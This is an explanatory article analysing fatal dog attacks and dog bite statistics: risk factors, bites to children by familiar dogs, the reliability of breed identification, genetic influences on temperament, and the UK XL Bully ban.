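In England and Wales, 10% of the people killed by dogs were under five and 30% were 75 or older, a group that makes up less than a tenth of the population. *Fatal Dog Attacks in Italy (2009–2025)* also finds more deaths than expected among young children and older people. Of the 42 deaths in England and Wales with a recorded location, 81% happened at home.

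One of the Colorado deaths involved several of these circumstances. A 76-year-old woman with dementia lived with about 14 dogs, including corgis, spaniels, bulldogs and boxers. Her daughter left her alone with them to run errands and came back to find her dead. A wound in her thigh had severed the main artery. Nobody saw the attack, but Zarei and Kelly suggest that confusion, an accidental provocation or a fall may have set it off.

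Other victims were healthy adults who met several dogs at once. Di Nunzio and colleagues describe a 61-year-old man who was picking olives when dogs from a neighboring property killed him. Police seized six dogs, and tooth marks and DNA linked two of them to the attack. None of the six had ever shown aggression toward people, and they had daily contact with an owner's four-year-old daughter. The two dogs may have been protecting their adolescent offspring. *A Multidisciplinary Approach to a Complex Fatal Attack* (Sacco, Galassi and colleagues, 2024) reports the death of a 20-year-old woman who met about 20 sheepdogs while walking in the woods. She played with them at first, but they attacked when the dominant dog arrived. The dogs were malnourished, and their owner kept them to guard a herd.

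A rate per dog is misleading when dogs attack together, because their risks aren't independent. If two dogs each had a one-in-a-million chance of attacking on a given day, and neither affected the other, both would attack on the same day about once in a trillion days. But dogs that live together react to the same stranger and to each other, so joint attacks are far more common than that.

### What 256 deaths had in common

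The most detailed American study of the circumstances of fatal dog attacks is *Co-occurrence of potentially preventable factors in 256 dog bite-related fatalities* (Patronek, Sacks and colleagues, 2013). The researchers found deaths from 2000–2009 through news reports, then compiled a history of each one from homicide detectives' and animal-control officers' reports and interviews with investigators. This gave them far more detail than death certificates or news stories alone. They looked for seven factors that somebody could have changed or guarded against. Two of the five authors worked for the National Canine Research Council, which opposes breed-specific laws.

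| Factor | Deaths | Share of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| No able-bodied person present to intervene | 223 | 87.1% |
| Victim barely knew the dog, or didn't know it at all | 218 | 85.2% |
| Owner had not neutered the dog | 216 | 84.4% |
| Victim less able to deal with a dog, because of age or physical condition | 198 | 77.4% |
| Owner kept the dog apart from regular, positive contact with people | 195 | 76.2% |
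| Owner had mismanaged dogs before | 96 | 37.5% |
| Owner had abused or neglected dogs | 54 | 21.1% |

Four or more of these factors were present in 206 deaths, or 80.5%. This overlap mostly follows from how common the first five factors are. If the seven factors had occurred independently among these deaths, each as often as in the table, about 87% of cases would have had at least four. So although people often cite the 80.5% as evidence that deaths happen when several things go wrong together, it adds little support for that claim, which may well be true.

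The study also cannot show how much any factor adds to the risk, because it has no comparison group. For example, if 84% of similar dogs that never killed anyone were also unneutered, unneutered dogs would be no more likely to kill than neutered ones. If only 20% were, the odds of a fatal attack would be about 20 times higher for an unneutered dog. The 256 deaths are consistent with either possibility. Even a large difference might not be due to neutering itself, since an owner who chains a dog in a yard all year may also be less likely to pay for the operation.

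Comparing these dogs with dogs that never bit anyone would help to show what leads to an attack, while a comparison with dogs that bit without killing would help to show what makes an attack fatal. The absence of anyone able to help probably matters most in making an attack fatal. The factors are still sensible things to check in a household, since leaving a toddler alone with an unfamiliar dog is a bad idea whatever the exact odds.

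### Deaths and bites per dog

At the 2023 rate, dogs in the United States kill one person for every 830,000 to 940,000 dog-years. They bit one person for every 14 dog-years, according to the household surveys of 2001–2003. If a dog spends ten hours a day around people, the death rate is one per 3 billion hours or more. About one dog in 70,000 to 80,000 would kill somebody over a twelve-year life if each death involved one dog. The share of dogs that take part in a fatal attack is higher, because several often attack together.

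When those surveys were done, about one bite in 240,000 was fatal. If Americans still suffer 4.5 million bites a year, about one in 47,000 is now fatal. But the last national survey of bites is more than twenty years old, so a rise in bites could account for some of the change.

The typical bite is mild. The National Canine Research Council's *Medically attended dog bites* notes that injuries from shoes and socks are almost four times as likely as dog bites to need a hospital stay. This comparison is fair for ordinary bites but almost useless for tracking the worst ones. The rise from 35 to 96 deaths a year added 61 cases, while emergency departments treat more than 300,000 people a year for dog bites, so deaths could triple without visibly changing the average severity.

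The worst cases also show that a good record guarantees little. The dogs that killed the olive picker had lived safely around a small child, and they would have seemed gentle on any average of their past behavior. But that record covered only familiar people and places, so it didn't show how they would treat a stranger near their young.

Whether a dog attack is fatal also depends on how frail the victim is and whether anyone is there to help. If an adult pulls the dog away after one bite, the victim may only need a visit to the emergency department, while the same attack on someone frail and alone can be fatal. The death rate could therefore rise because more old people live alone with several dogs, even if the dogs are no more likely to attack.

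## Young children bitten by the family dog

Tuckel and Milczarski calculated that from 2005 to 2018, American emergency departments treated about 203 dog bites a year for every 100,000 children aged five to nine. The rate was 184 for children under five, 109 for adults aged 20 to 44, and 59 for people aged 65 and over. The margins of error for the two youngest groups overlap, so either could have the higher rate. In Scotland, Hooper and colleagues looked at advice-line calls, emergency visits and admissions, and found that rates for all three were highest at ages one to nine and lower for babies under one.

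Several recent hospital studies describe where dogs bite children and whose dogs they are. Nakasian, Hofer and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiology and outcomes of pediatric dog bites*, reviewed 711 emergency visits to a children's hospital in Columbus, Ohio. Maduemem, Hey and colleagues (2025), in *Burden of Paediatric Dog Bite Injuries on the Emergency Department*, did the same for 172 children in Blackpool, England, and Lee, Tiourin and colleagues did so for 967 in Orange County, California. *Consequences of COVID-19 Lockdown on Children and Their Pets* gives figures from an Italian hospital before and during the pandemic.

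| Series | Children treated | Face, head or neck | Family's own dog | Any dog the child knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakasian and colleagues, Columbus, 2023–24 | 711 visits | 66% | 41% | 87% |
| Maduemem and colleagues, Blackpool, 2021–23 | 172 | 51% (face only) | 44% | 80% |
| Lee and colleagues, Orange County, 2013–18 | 967 | 62% of wounds | 33% | At least 56% |
| Italian hospital, 2014–19 | About 41 a year | 43% | 32% | Not given |
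| Italian hospital, 2020 | 30 | 72% | 73% | Not given |

Outside the pandemic year, the family's own dog caused between a third and just under half of these injuries. The higher percentages often quoted for "familiar" dogs also include injuries caused by the dogs of relatives, friends and neighbors.

Younger children are more likely to be bitten on the face. Dog Welfare Project's *Offering Better Care* summarizes American data in which 82.5% of bitten children under three had facial injuries, while among teenagers the most common site was the hand or arm, at 40.9%. Wounds to the face, head and neck need more treatment. The Columbus hospital admitted 17% of children with these wounds and 6.5% of the others, and the difference remained after adjusting for age and weight. In Orange County, surgeons repaired 16% of head and neck wounds in an operating room, compared with 3% of wounds elsewhere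 on the body.

Part of that gap comes from how doctors treat faces and small children. Lee and colleagues note that a young child who can't cooperate may need an operating room for a repair that doctors would otherwise do at the bedside. A serious injury to a toddler therefore doesn't prove that the dog bit unusually hard. A snap that leaves punctures in an adult's forearm can tear a child's lip, and even a small dog can reach the face of a child on the floor. In Blackpool, 25 children needed specialist surgical care. Staff recorded the dog's breed in 15 of those cases, including three French bulldogs and two dachshunds.

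Familiar dogs had bitten 22 of those 25 children. They cause most of the serious injuries mainly because they do most of the biting. Of the children they bit, 16% needed specialist care, compared with 9% of those bitten by unfamiliar dogs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why household surveys point to strangers' dogs

In the Cheshire household survey, unfamiliar dogs caused 54.7% of bites. The usual explanation for the conflict with hospital data is that hospitals see the worst injuries, and parents are more likely to seek help for a wounded face than for a nipped hand. The Blackpool figures partly support this, since familiar dogs caused 84 of the 88 facial bites. But familiar dogs would still be in the majority if facial bites were excluded, because they also caused 53 of the 84 bites (63%) to other parts of the body.

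Age probably explains much of the remaining difference between the Cheshire survey and the hospital series. The survey left out children under five, and its respondents were about 53 on average. Adults go out alone and meet other people's dogs in streets and parks, while two-year-olds mostly meet dogs that adults introduce them to. The survey also covered bites over respondents' whole lives, most of them minor, whereas the hospital series cover children's injuries that needed treatment.

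The share of children's dog bites that come from family dogs also depends on how much time children spend with them. Before the pandemic, the Italian hospital treated about 13 children a year for bites by family dogs and 28 for bites by other dogs. In 2020 it treated 22 for bites by family dogs and 8 for bites by others. Lockdown could explain this change even if family dogs became no more aggressive, because it kept children at home with them and away from other dogs. Menk, Mahabee-Gittens and Pomerantz (2024), in *The effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on pediatric dog bite injuries*, found that bite visits at a Cincinnati children's hospital were 1.5 times as frequent in the first year of the pandemic as before it, then fell most of the way back in the second.

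The family dog can account for more bites than strange dogs and still be less dangerous per hour of contact. If a child spends three hours a day near the family dog and five minutes near strange dogs, and the family dog accounts for four times as many bites, a strange dog is nine times as likely to bite in any given minute. Families can't easily use that comparison to protect a child, though, because most of the child's exposure to dogs is at home.

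### What the child was doing

Reisner, Nance and colleagues (2011), in *Behavioural characteristics associated with dog bites to children*, interviewed 203 bitten children, or their parents, at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Most of the children under seven were bitten indoors after making a friendly approach to a familiar dog that was keeping still, and 70% of bites in this age group were to the face. The older children had mostly been active, often outdoors, and not interacting with the dog, which they usually didn't know. They were bitten mainly on the arms and legs.

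Between 2002 and 2005, the University of Pennsylvania's veterinary behavior clinic saw 103 dogs that had bitten 111 children whose age and circumstances it could establish. Among children under six, 44% of bites involved a dog guarding food or some other possession, compared with 18% among older children. Another 18% of the bites to children under six followed something that probably hurt the dog, such as the child stepping or falling on it, and none of the bites to older children did. Dogs that bit unfamiliar children were most often defending a house or yard, and in most of those cases the child was only present or passing by.

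In a typical bite to a toddler, the dog might be lying in a corner with a chew when the child walks over. The dog turns its head away and stiffens, but the child doesn't recognize the warning and bends to hug it. The dog has no easy way out and snaps at the nearest part of the child, which is the face. An adult reaching for the same chew would more likely be bitten on the hand.

Tulloch and colleagues counted 595 English hospital admissions for dog bites among children under one over two decades. Of these, 43 were in the first month of life, 86 in the next five months (about 17 a month) and 466 in the second half of the first year (about 78 a month). The later rise comes at the age when babies begin to crawl and can reach the dog themselves. The higher figure for newborns could reflect dogs meeting a baby for the first time, though the numbers early in life are small.

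Hospital staff often attribute these bites to a child's mistake. Staff in Columbus recorded what happened before the bite in 441 cases, and Nakasian and colleagues classed 42% as following inappropriate behavior, such as rough play, disturbing a sleeping dog or interfering with its food. In another 21%, the child was playing normally or petting, cuddling or hugging the dog, which the researchers classed as appropriate. A further 23% were "unprovoked", which may only mean that nobody noticed a trigger. So at least as many bites followed ordinary behavior or no observed trigger as followed behavior that a parent would have known to stop.

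### Misreading the dog

Dogs often give some warning before they bite. *Online videos indicate human and dog behaviour preceding dog bites* examines YouTube clips and finds that people touched, stood over or leaned over the dog more often from about 20 seconds before the bite. The dog's posture also changed, and this was easier to see than the small signals that trainers teach owners to look for. People choose which clips to film and post, so these bites may not be typical, and the study can't show that leaning over a dog causes a bite. But 20 seconds would be long enough for an adult who understood what was happening to step in.

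Young children often misread a dog's warning signals. *Teaching Children and Parents to Understand Dog Signaling* tested how people judged dogs showing different degrees of distress. Before any teaching, three-year-olds correctly judged 47% of the signals of escalating conflict, the plainest kind. Four-year-olds managed 55% and five-year-olds 64%. Nearly two-thirds of the three-year-olds' errors were calling the dog happy, so in about one answer in three they took a threatening dog for a contented one, a mistake that gives a child a reason to move closer.

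Part of young children's difficulty in recognizing aggression is specific to dogs. In *Matters of development and experience*, four-year-olds recognized aggression in people more often than in dogs, and they judged aggressive dogs more favorably than six-year-olds or adults did. Six-year-olds who had experience with dogs recognized aggression as well in dogs as in people.

According to *How Parents Perceive the Potential Risk of a Child-Dog Interaction*, adults easily recognize when a dog is escalating a conflict, but they find it much harder to identify the signals a dog gives when it is trying to avoid or defuse one. Because these signals come earlier, a parent who misses them may not notice the danger until the child already has an arm around the dog's neck.

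### With an adult present

Most young children who are bitten have an adult nearby. In Blackpool, staff recorded an adult as present in 153 of 172 cases and absent in four, and did not record either way in the other 15. Maduemem and colleagues also cite the Philadelphia interviews, in which parents were present for 84% of bites to preschool children.

These figures show that an adult's presence doesn't guarantee safety. To tell whether it helps, we would also need to know how much of children's time with dogs is supervised, which neither study measured. For small children, 90% and 99% are both plausible. Based on the 157 Blackpool cases with a clear record, if the share is 99%, bites are about 2.6 times as frequent per hour without an adult present as with one. If it is 90%, they are only about a quarter as frequent.

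An adult's presence may do more to limit the injury than to prevent the bite. Staff recorded an adult as present for 72% of the Blackpool children who needed specialist care and 92% of the rest. That difference is larger than chance would usually produce, and it fits the American deaths, most of which happened when nobody was able to intervene. But the evidence is weak, because in most cases without a confirmed adult, staff didn't note whether one was there, and those treating a badly hurt child may have had less time to take notes.

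How an adult supervises probably matters more than whether one is in the room. *Caregiver Reports of Interactions between Children up to 6 Years* asked more than 300 caregivers how they supervised and how their children behaved with the family dog. Caregivers who allowed more unsafe behavior reported that their children disturbed the resting dog more often, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.55. More attentive caregivers reported less of this, but the correlation was weaker, at −0.29. Caregivers reported on both their own behavior and their children's, and the study did not measure bites. Still, hospital records count an adult who lets a toddler climb on a sleeping dog as present, even though that adult offers the child little protection.

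### What a clean record covers

In the Pennsylvania clinic's records, 66% of the dogs with a known history had never bitten a child before, which partly supports parents, who often say that the dog had never done anything like this. But only 19% had never bitten anyone, so most had given some warning, often by biting an adult. Many of the dogs with no earlier bite had bared their teeth or shown other aggression. Owners are more likely to take a dog to a specialist after several bites than after one, so the share of first-time biters among all dogs that bite children is probably higher than 19%.

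Most of the clinic's dogs also had problems that an owner could overlook. Screening found signs of anxiety in 77%, and vets found or suspected a medical condition in half, most often in the joints, bones or skin. In 14% of the dogs, they diagnosed pain as a factor in the aggression. The clinic had no comparison group of ordinary pets, so these figures don't show how much anxiety or illness raises the risk. A sore hip could plausibly make a dog stop tolerating being leaned on, and its years of good behavior would then no longer predict how it will react.

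The number of years a dog has gone without biting is a poor measure of how thoroughly it has been tested. At the average American rate of one bite per 14 dog-years, about 70% of dogs would go five years without biting anyone, so a clean five-year record is weak evidence that a dog is safe even with the adults it lived with, and weaker evidence that it is safe with an infant. A dog in a household of adults may never have had a child crawl toward its bowl, fall on it or grab its ear.

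The risk in those situations can be far higher than the yearly average. *Dog Bite Risk* describes a study of children aged two to five who often pulled their family dog's tail, hair or paws. The dogs bit or tried to bite on nearly a third of those occasions, though some of the attempts may have been mild, and they tolerated the pulling on the other occasions. If every dog had a one-in-three chance of reacting each time, only about 2% would tolerate ten pulls in a row. Tolerating ten pulls would therefore be real evidence that a dog is unusually patient with toddlers, but ten years without a bite would not be if nobody had pulled its tail.

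Families can't safely run that test on purpose, and the child keeps changing. If a dog has lived calmly for six months beside a baby who stays where adults put it, that doesn't show how the dog will react once the baby can crawl.

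## Attributing bites to breeds

Between 1979 and 1998, pit bull-type dogs took part in 76 of 238 fatal attacks in the United States, and Rottweilers took part in 44. "Pit bull" refers to a loose group of breeds and mixes that people class together by appearance. Sacks, Gilchrist and colleagues compiled these figures from news reports and a register kept by the Humane Society of the United States for *Breeds of dogs involved in fatal human attacks in the United States* (2000).

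Determining which breeds are more likely to attack requires bite rates, not just counts like these. To compare rates, researchers would need to correctly identify the dogs that bite, count all dogs of each breed, and account for how owners keep their dogs. Bites by each breed would also need to be equally likely to be reported. The available data fall short on all four requirements, but some of the errors are too small to explain the pattern in deaths.

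### Identifying the dog

Most mixed-breed dogs have no papers, so whoever records a bite usually has to judge the breed by eye. Voith, Ingram and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Adoption Agency Breed Identification and DNA Breed Identification of Dogs*, checked 20 adopted dogs. Agencies had named specific breeds for 16 of them, but DNA showed a named breed among the main ones in the dog's ancestry in only four cases. Voith's team later showed videos of the 20 dogs to more than 900 people expected to know dogs well. According to Faunalytics' *Comparison Of Visual And DNA Breed Identification Of Dogs*, these viewers often disagreed with the DNA results and with each other.

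Bite statistics need only an easier judgment, such as whether a dog is a pit bull type. In *Inconsistent identification of pit bull-type dogs by shelter staff*, Olson, Levy and colleagues (2015) asked 16 staff at four shelters to assess 120 dogs, 30 at each shelter. DNA tests identified 25 of the dogs as pit bull types, while the staff collectively gave that label to 62. Individual staff members recognized 33% to 75% of the true pit bull types. Some mislabeled none of the other dogs as pit bull types, and one mislabeled 48%.

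Mislabeling other dogs as a given type can greatly inflate that type's bite count, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 dogs each bite someone, and 100 of them belong to type X. Observers correctly identify 80% of those 100, but also mislabel 10% of the other 900 as type X. Type X is then blamed for 170 bites instead of 100, and only 80 of those 170 labels (47%) are correct. The 10% error rate produces more false labels than correct ones because it applies to nine times as many dogs.

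Some observers are much more accurate. *A canine identity crisis* (Gunter, Barber and Wynne, 2018) compared staff labels with DNA results for 384 dogs at a San Diego shelter. The staff recognized 87 of the 114 dogs with at least a quarter pit bull-type ancestry, and wrongly applied the label to only four of the other 270. With those error rates, type X in the example would be blamed for about 90 bites, slightly fewer than it caused, and 85% of those attributions would be correct. So visual identification doesn't always exaggerate a breed's share of bites. But the San Diego staff had breed guides and could study each dog, whereas a bite victim may see the dog for only a few seconds.

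Most of the 27 dogs that staff missed were only one-quarter pit bull type, and staff most often listed them as Labrador mixes. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much pit bull ancestry a dog needs to count as a pit bull type. A dog with one pit bull grandparent has three of other breeds, and those three may matter more for predicting its behavior.

DNA tests aren't a perfect standard either. For *Evaluation of Two Commercial DNA-Based Breed Identification Tests for Pit Bull-Type Dogs*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent samples from 21 dogs in Taiwan to two companies. Both companies returned results for 16 dogs and named the same main breed for eight of them. Some of the disagreement was between the American Pit Bull Terrier and the American Staffordshire Terrier. That distinction matters for a law that lists breeds by name, but much less for bite statistics, which usually group the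 two together.

Breed labels for dogs in fatal attacks are more accurate than these studies might suggest. Patronek and colleagues reviewed 256 deaths, mainly to study preventable factors, and could establish a valid breed in only 45 cases. News reports and animal-control records gave different breeds for 40% of dogs, but that figure counts "Rottweiler" and "Rottweiler mix" as different. When any overlap counted as agreement, the two sources conflicted for 14% of dogs that attacked alone and 11% of those that attacked in groups. For 46 dogs, the researchers could compare the news label with a pedigree, known parentage or a DNA test, and the label overlapped with the true breed every time. Overlap is a lenient test, and dogs with papers are probably easier to identify, but the result is still evidence that reporters' labels for dogs that kill are not mostly wrong.

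### Counting the dogs that didn't bite

Sacks and colleagues didn't calculate rates of fatal attacks for each breed because nobody had reliable counts of dogs by breed. In their example, a breed with 10,000 dogs and ten fatal attacks would have a rate ten times higher than a breed with a million dogs and 100 fatal attacks. The CDC later warned that their list of fatal attacks can't show which breeds are most likely to bite or kill.

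Rottweilers show how much a breed's popularity affects the number of deaths attributed to it. The American Kennel Club registered 24,195 Rottweilers between 1979 and 1982, and the breed killed nobody in the researchers' data. It registered 272,273 between 1983 and 1990, when there were six deaths, and 692,799 between 1991 and 1998, when there were 33. Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in dogs. Deaths per 100,000 registrations also rose from 2.2 to 4.8, partly because many dogs registered in the 1980s were still alive in the 1990s. The breeds with the most attributed deaths also change over time. German Shepherds led an earlier count covering 1975–1980, with 16 deaths to the Rottweiler's one.

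Registrations and licenses don't count breeds reliably, because owners of some breeds may be less likely to register their dogs. How the breed is defined can matter even more. Pit bulls made up 2.9% of dogs in the licensing data that Lee and colleagues used for Orange County, California. At the shelter in neighboring San Diego County, 30.7% of dogs had at least one pit bull-type great-grandparent. Pit bull-type dogs probably make up a larger share of dogs in shelters than in homes, but the tenfold gap also reflects the difference between the breeds owners report and the ancestry DNA tests can detect.

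The labels used to count bites and to count dogs therefore need to match. Suppose type X makes up 5% of dogs and accounts for 10% of bites, so its true rate is twice the average. With the error rates in the earlier example, observers would attribute 17% of bites to it. Dividing by its true 5% share of dogs would exaggerate its rate to 3.4 times the average. If the same observers had also labeled the whole dog population, they would have called 13.5% of dogs type X. Its rate would then look only 1.26 times the average, because labels that match but are inaccurate still hide most of the difference.

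Pit bull-type dogs and Rottweilers, including crosses, accounted for 67% of the 27 dog-bite deaths that Sacks and colleagues found for 1997–98. Even without a good count of dogs by breed, we can calculate that these dogs would have had to make up about 67% of all dogs for their share of deaths to be proportionate to their numbers.

| Assumed share of all dogs | Death rate compared with other dogs |
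|---|---|
| 10% | 18 times as high |
| 20% | 8 times |
| 30% | 4.7 times |
| 67% | The same |

Sacks and colleagues thought it extremely unlikely that the two groups made up anywhere near 60% of American dogs, and concluded that there appeared to be "a breed-specific problem with fatalities". Misidentification alone is unlikely to explain this. If the two groups made up 20% of dogs and 20% of dogs that killed, then even observers who recognized every true case would have had to wrongly assign 58% of the other dogs that killed to these groups to reach 67%, a higher error rate than that of the least accurate of Olson's shelter staff.

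### Press coverage and missing attacks

News coverage of pit bull-type dogs has been harsh since the 1980s. Tesler and McThomas (2025), in *How Changing Portraits and Opinions of "Pit Bulls" Undermined Breed-Specific Legislation*, describe a cycle in which a serious attack led to sensational stories, which officials cited as fact when they restricted the dogs. In 1984, after American Pit Bull Terriers seriously injured a girl near Tijeras, New Mexico, local reports repeatedly called pit bulls vicious. The village council passed the first American ban on them that year and later defended it in court in similar language. Tesler and McThomas also used software to analyze coverage from 2009 to 2017 and found it persistently unfavorable. On Twitter and Instagram, by contrast, pit bulls received more positive posts than any other breed.

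This is good evidence of hostile coverage, but it doesn't show that newspapers are more likely to report an attack by a pit bull than an equally serious one by another breed. To test that, researchers would need to start from medical records and check which attacks newspapers reported.

Selective reporting could distort the figures for deaths only to a limited extent. Earlier research had suggested that the search method used by Sacks and colleagues found about 74% of fatal attacks. If that held in 1997–98, about nine deaths were missing. Even if other breeds caused all of them, pit bull-type dogs and Rottweilers would still account for about half of the deaths. If these two groups made up 10% of dogs, their death rate would be almost nine times that of other dogs. Selective reporting and misidentification together could explain more of this difference than either alone, but both would have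 to be severe.

Data on ordinary bites leave much more room for bias, because most of these bites are never officially recorded. If people bitten by a pit bull were twice as likely to report it as people bitten by a spaniel, pit bulls would appear to bite twice as often even if the true rates were equal.

Reputation can also affect how people label a dog. Someone who has read about pit bull attacks may be quicker to call a stocky, short-haired dog a pit bull once it has bitten. Shelters and owners have an incentive to avoid that label. Tesler and McThomas cite a study in which shelter dogs described as pit bulls waited more than three times as long for a home as similar-looking dogs with other labels. If people call a dog a Labrador mix until it bites and a pit bull afterwards, its bite is counted against pit bulls but the dog is left out of the pit bull population, which inflates the breed's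 bite rate.

### Owners and settings

Even a perfectly measured difference in bite rates between breeds might be due to the dogs' owners. Sacks and colleagues point out that people who want an aggressive dog, or who manage dogs badly, may prefer certain breeds. They also cite a 1991 study in Denver in which chained dogs were 2.8 times as likely to bite as unchained dogs, and unneutered dogs were 2.6 times as likely to bite as neutered ones.

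If 40% of one breed's owners chained their dogs, compared with 10% of other owners, and chaining were the only thing that affected biting, the breed would bite about 1.5 times as often as other dogs. Chaining alone could raise that ratio to at most 2.8, if every dog of that breed were chained and no other dog were. Several such factors together could produce a larger ratio, and the worst owners may differ in ways that nobody recorded. The Denver figures may overstate the effect of chaining, because some owners chain a dog after it becomes aggressive.

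In the deaths reviewed by Patronek and colleagues, owners had left the dogs unneutered in 93% of cases involving dogs kept apart from the family, compared with 60% of those involving family dogs. A breed comparison that adjusts for neutering but not for isolation would still mix up the effects of breed and home.

### How badly they bite

Comparing the severity of bites does not require a dog census, because it includes only dogs that bit someone. The children's hospital data from Orange County contain both kinds of comparison, and the one for severity is much more convincing.

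Lee and colleagues report that pit bulls were 8.53 times as likely to bite as other dogs, but their own counts don't support that number. Pit bulls accounted for 7.75% of the children bitten, about 2.7 times their 2.9% share of licensed dogs. The breed was unknown in 61% of cases, and excluding those raises the ratio to about seven. Lee and colleagues also describe the comparison group inconsistently, as German Shepherds in the abstract and as all dogs in the county in the detailed results. German Shepherds and pit bulls each bit about 2.2 children per 1,000 licensed dogs of their breed over the study period.

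The severity of the wounds differed far more. About 35% of pit bull wounds needed repair in an operating room, compared with 17% of German Shepherd wounds and 10% of wounds from all other dogs of known breed. Chihuahuas and their mixes bit almost as many children as pit bulls did (68 compared with 75), but only one of the 75 wounds from the Chihuahua group needed repair in an operating room.

Size probably explains much of this. Patronek and colleagues found that 79% of deaths involved dogs weighing between 23 and 45 kilograms, and only 5% involved lighter dogs. But German Shepherds are also large, so size is unlikely to explain the whole difference between them and pit bulls. Pit bulls may bite differently. Staff or victims may also have more readily called a dog a pit bull after a severe injury, which would make the breed's bites look worse than they were.

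Gunter and colleagues cite Irish research in which bites from legally restricted breeds were no more severe, and no more likely to need further medical treatment, than bites from other breeds. Ireland's restricted list covers several breeds, so this result doesn't rule out a difference for one of them. Still, the evidence for greater severity is strongest for particular breeds in particular hospitals, and it doesn't extend to every breed a government has called dangerous.

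### Differences in temperament

Breeds differ in average behavior, but dogs also vary widely within breeds. Gunter and colleagues describe two studies that found both patterns, an owner questionnaire covering 7,124 dogs of 30 breeds and direct behavioral tests of 13,097 dogs of 31 breeds. In the questionnaire study, individual differences within a breed were often at least as large as those between breeds.

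*Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes* (Morrill, Hekman and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known estimate of how much breed matters. The researchers surveyed the owners of 18,385 dogs, purebred and mixed, and analyzed the DNA of 2,155. Breed explained about 9% of the variation in behavior among individual dogs. Heritability, the share of variation in the population studied that genetic differences accounted for, was nevertheless above 25% for most of the behavioral traits.

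These two results are compatible because dogs of the same breed also differ genetically. Border collies are more responsive to people than the average dog, but Morrill and colleagues found that individual border collies varied widely, including those whose breed was confirmed by DNA. A breeder could select for calmer dogs within a breed even if a buyer could predict little about any one puppy from the breed's average.

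The link to breed seems weaker still for aggression. Morrill and colleagues measured a similar trait, agonistic threshold. The National Canine Research Council notes that genetics explained almost none of the variation in this trait, and concludes that it is useless for predicting an individual dog's behavior. That conclusion is reasonable, but aggression could still be inherited. The study relied on owners' answers, which are imprecise, and imprecision makes a trait look less heritable than it is.

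A newer survey, *Influence of early life adversity and breed on aggression and fear* (Espinosa, Zapata and colleagues, 2025), also found a modest effect in owners' reports on 4,497 dogs. Groups of genetically related breeds accounted for about 3% of the variation in aggression after adjusting for other factors, about as much as whether the dog lived with a child. Some breeds, including Siberian Huskies, showed a larger rise in aggression after early adversity, while Labradors showed almost none. This could mean that genes affect how a dog responds to bad experiences. But the researchers tested 34 breeds and found three significant differences in aggression, and we would expect one or two by chance alone.

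Other recent studies look for genetic differences within a single breed. *Genetic and Gene-by-Environment Influences on Aggressiveness in Dogs*, a systematic review, covers 33 papers, 23 of which looked for the biological basis of aggression, such as particular genes or hormones. *GWAS for behavioral traits in golden retrievers* compared DNA with owners' ratings and found genetic variants associated with behavior. Marinescu, Svartberg and colleagues (2026) took the same approach with German Shepherds in *The Genetic Architecture of Behavior in the German Shepherd Dog*. Golden retrievers tend to score low for aggression, so the breed differs from others on average, but its members also differ genetically from one another.

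*Natural Born Detourers* objects that many readers took the 9% figure as proof that breeds have few or no inherited differences in behavior, despite long experience of using particular breeds for particular work. The objection is fair, because 9% is an average over many traits and breeds, and a few specialized behaviors can differ much more. But skill at herding or guarding sheep is weak evidence about how likely a dog is to attack a person.

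### Small averages and rare extremes

A small difference in average temperament can produce a large difference in rare attacks. Suppose two equally common breeds have aggression scores that follow the same bell curve, except that one breed's average is 0.6 standard deviations higher (the standard deviation measures how widely scores vary). Breed then explains about 8% of the variation in scores, close to the figure from Morrill and colleagues. If you picked one dog at random from each breed, the dog from the calmer breed would be more aggressive about a third of the time.

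The gap widens as the threshold for serious aggression rises:

| Threshold, measured from the calmer breed's average | Calmer breed above it | Other breed above it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the average | 50% | 73% | 1.5 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 2.3% | 8.1% | 3.5 |
| 3 standard deviations above | 0.13% | 0.82% | 6 |
| 4 standard deviations above | 3 in 100,000 | 34 in 100,000 | 11 |

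These ratios are arithmetic, not measurements of real breeds. If breed differences in aggression are smaller than 0.6 standard deviations, as the surveys suggest for many breeds, the ratios shrink. Aggression in the most extreme dogs may also not follow a bell curve, since illness, abuse or deliberate training could make a dog dangerous whatever its breed. Owner surveys are too small to settle this, because at the 2023 American death rate a sample of 18,385 dogs would be expected to kill someone about once every 50 years.

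Differences in severity multiply differences in behavior. If one breed makes ten times as many serious attacks as another, and each attack is three times as likely to kill, its rate of fatal attacks is 30 times as high. Even two breeds with identical temperaments could have very different rates of fatal attacks if one weighs 40 kilograms and the other weighs four. So the 9% figure doesn't refute the pattern in fatal attacks, because it measures differences in ordinary behavior, not how much damage a dog can do.

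Fatal attacks are too rare for the pattern across breeds to predict much about an individual dog. Pit bull-type dogs and Rottweilers were involved in about nine known deaths a year in 1997–98. If they made up a tenth of the roughly 55 million dogs in the United States at the time, that was about one death a year for every 600,000 of these dogs.

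## The XL Bully: the rise in deaths and the UK ban

From 2021 to 2023, XL Bullies were involved in about half of the fatal dog attacks that the British press reported, although they probably made up less than 2% of the country's dogs. The government announced a ban within two years of the first of these deaths.

### A new type of dog

American breeders developed the American Bully from pit bull-type dogs in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the XL is its largest variety. Skeptic's *American Bully XL Attacks and the Campaign That Banned the Breed*, written by the leader of the campaign for a ban, traces at least one line to champion fighting dogs. Britain had banned pit bull terriers in 1991, but XL Bullies were too big to match the description of the banned type, so people could breed and sell them legally. At the height of the dogs' popularity, a puppy cost up to $4,000, compared with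 about $2,600 for a golden retriever.

The government's guidance defines an XL Bully by its appearance. According to the BBC, a male must be at least 20 inches (51 cm) tall at the shoulder, a female slightly less, and the dog must have a substantial number of other features, such as a blocky head and a muscular body.

The first UK death that the press attributed to an XL Bully was in November 2021, when a ten-year-old boy was killed while visiting a school friend in Wales. Skeptic attributes two of the four deaths from dog attacks that year to American Bullies, five of the ten in 2022 and five of the nine in 2023. But the Independent's *XL bully ban upheld after campaigners lose Court of Appeal challenge* gives at least six of ten for 2022, and press reports clearly name an XL Bully in only four of the 2023 deaths. Some of the dogs were hard to classify. Reports described one that killed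 its owner in 2022 as either an XL Bully or a Cane Corso, and another as a cross between the two.

### The ban and its later changes

On 14 September 2023, two dogs that police believed to be XL Bullies killed a man in Staffordshire. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a ban the next day. The environment secretary, Thérèse Coffey, told Parliament in *Dangerous Dogs* (2023) that the rise in attacks and deaths appeared to be "driven by this type of dog". She also said the government would have to convene experts to define the type before banning it.

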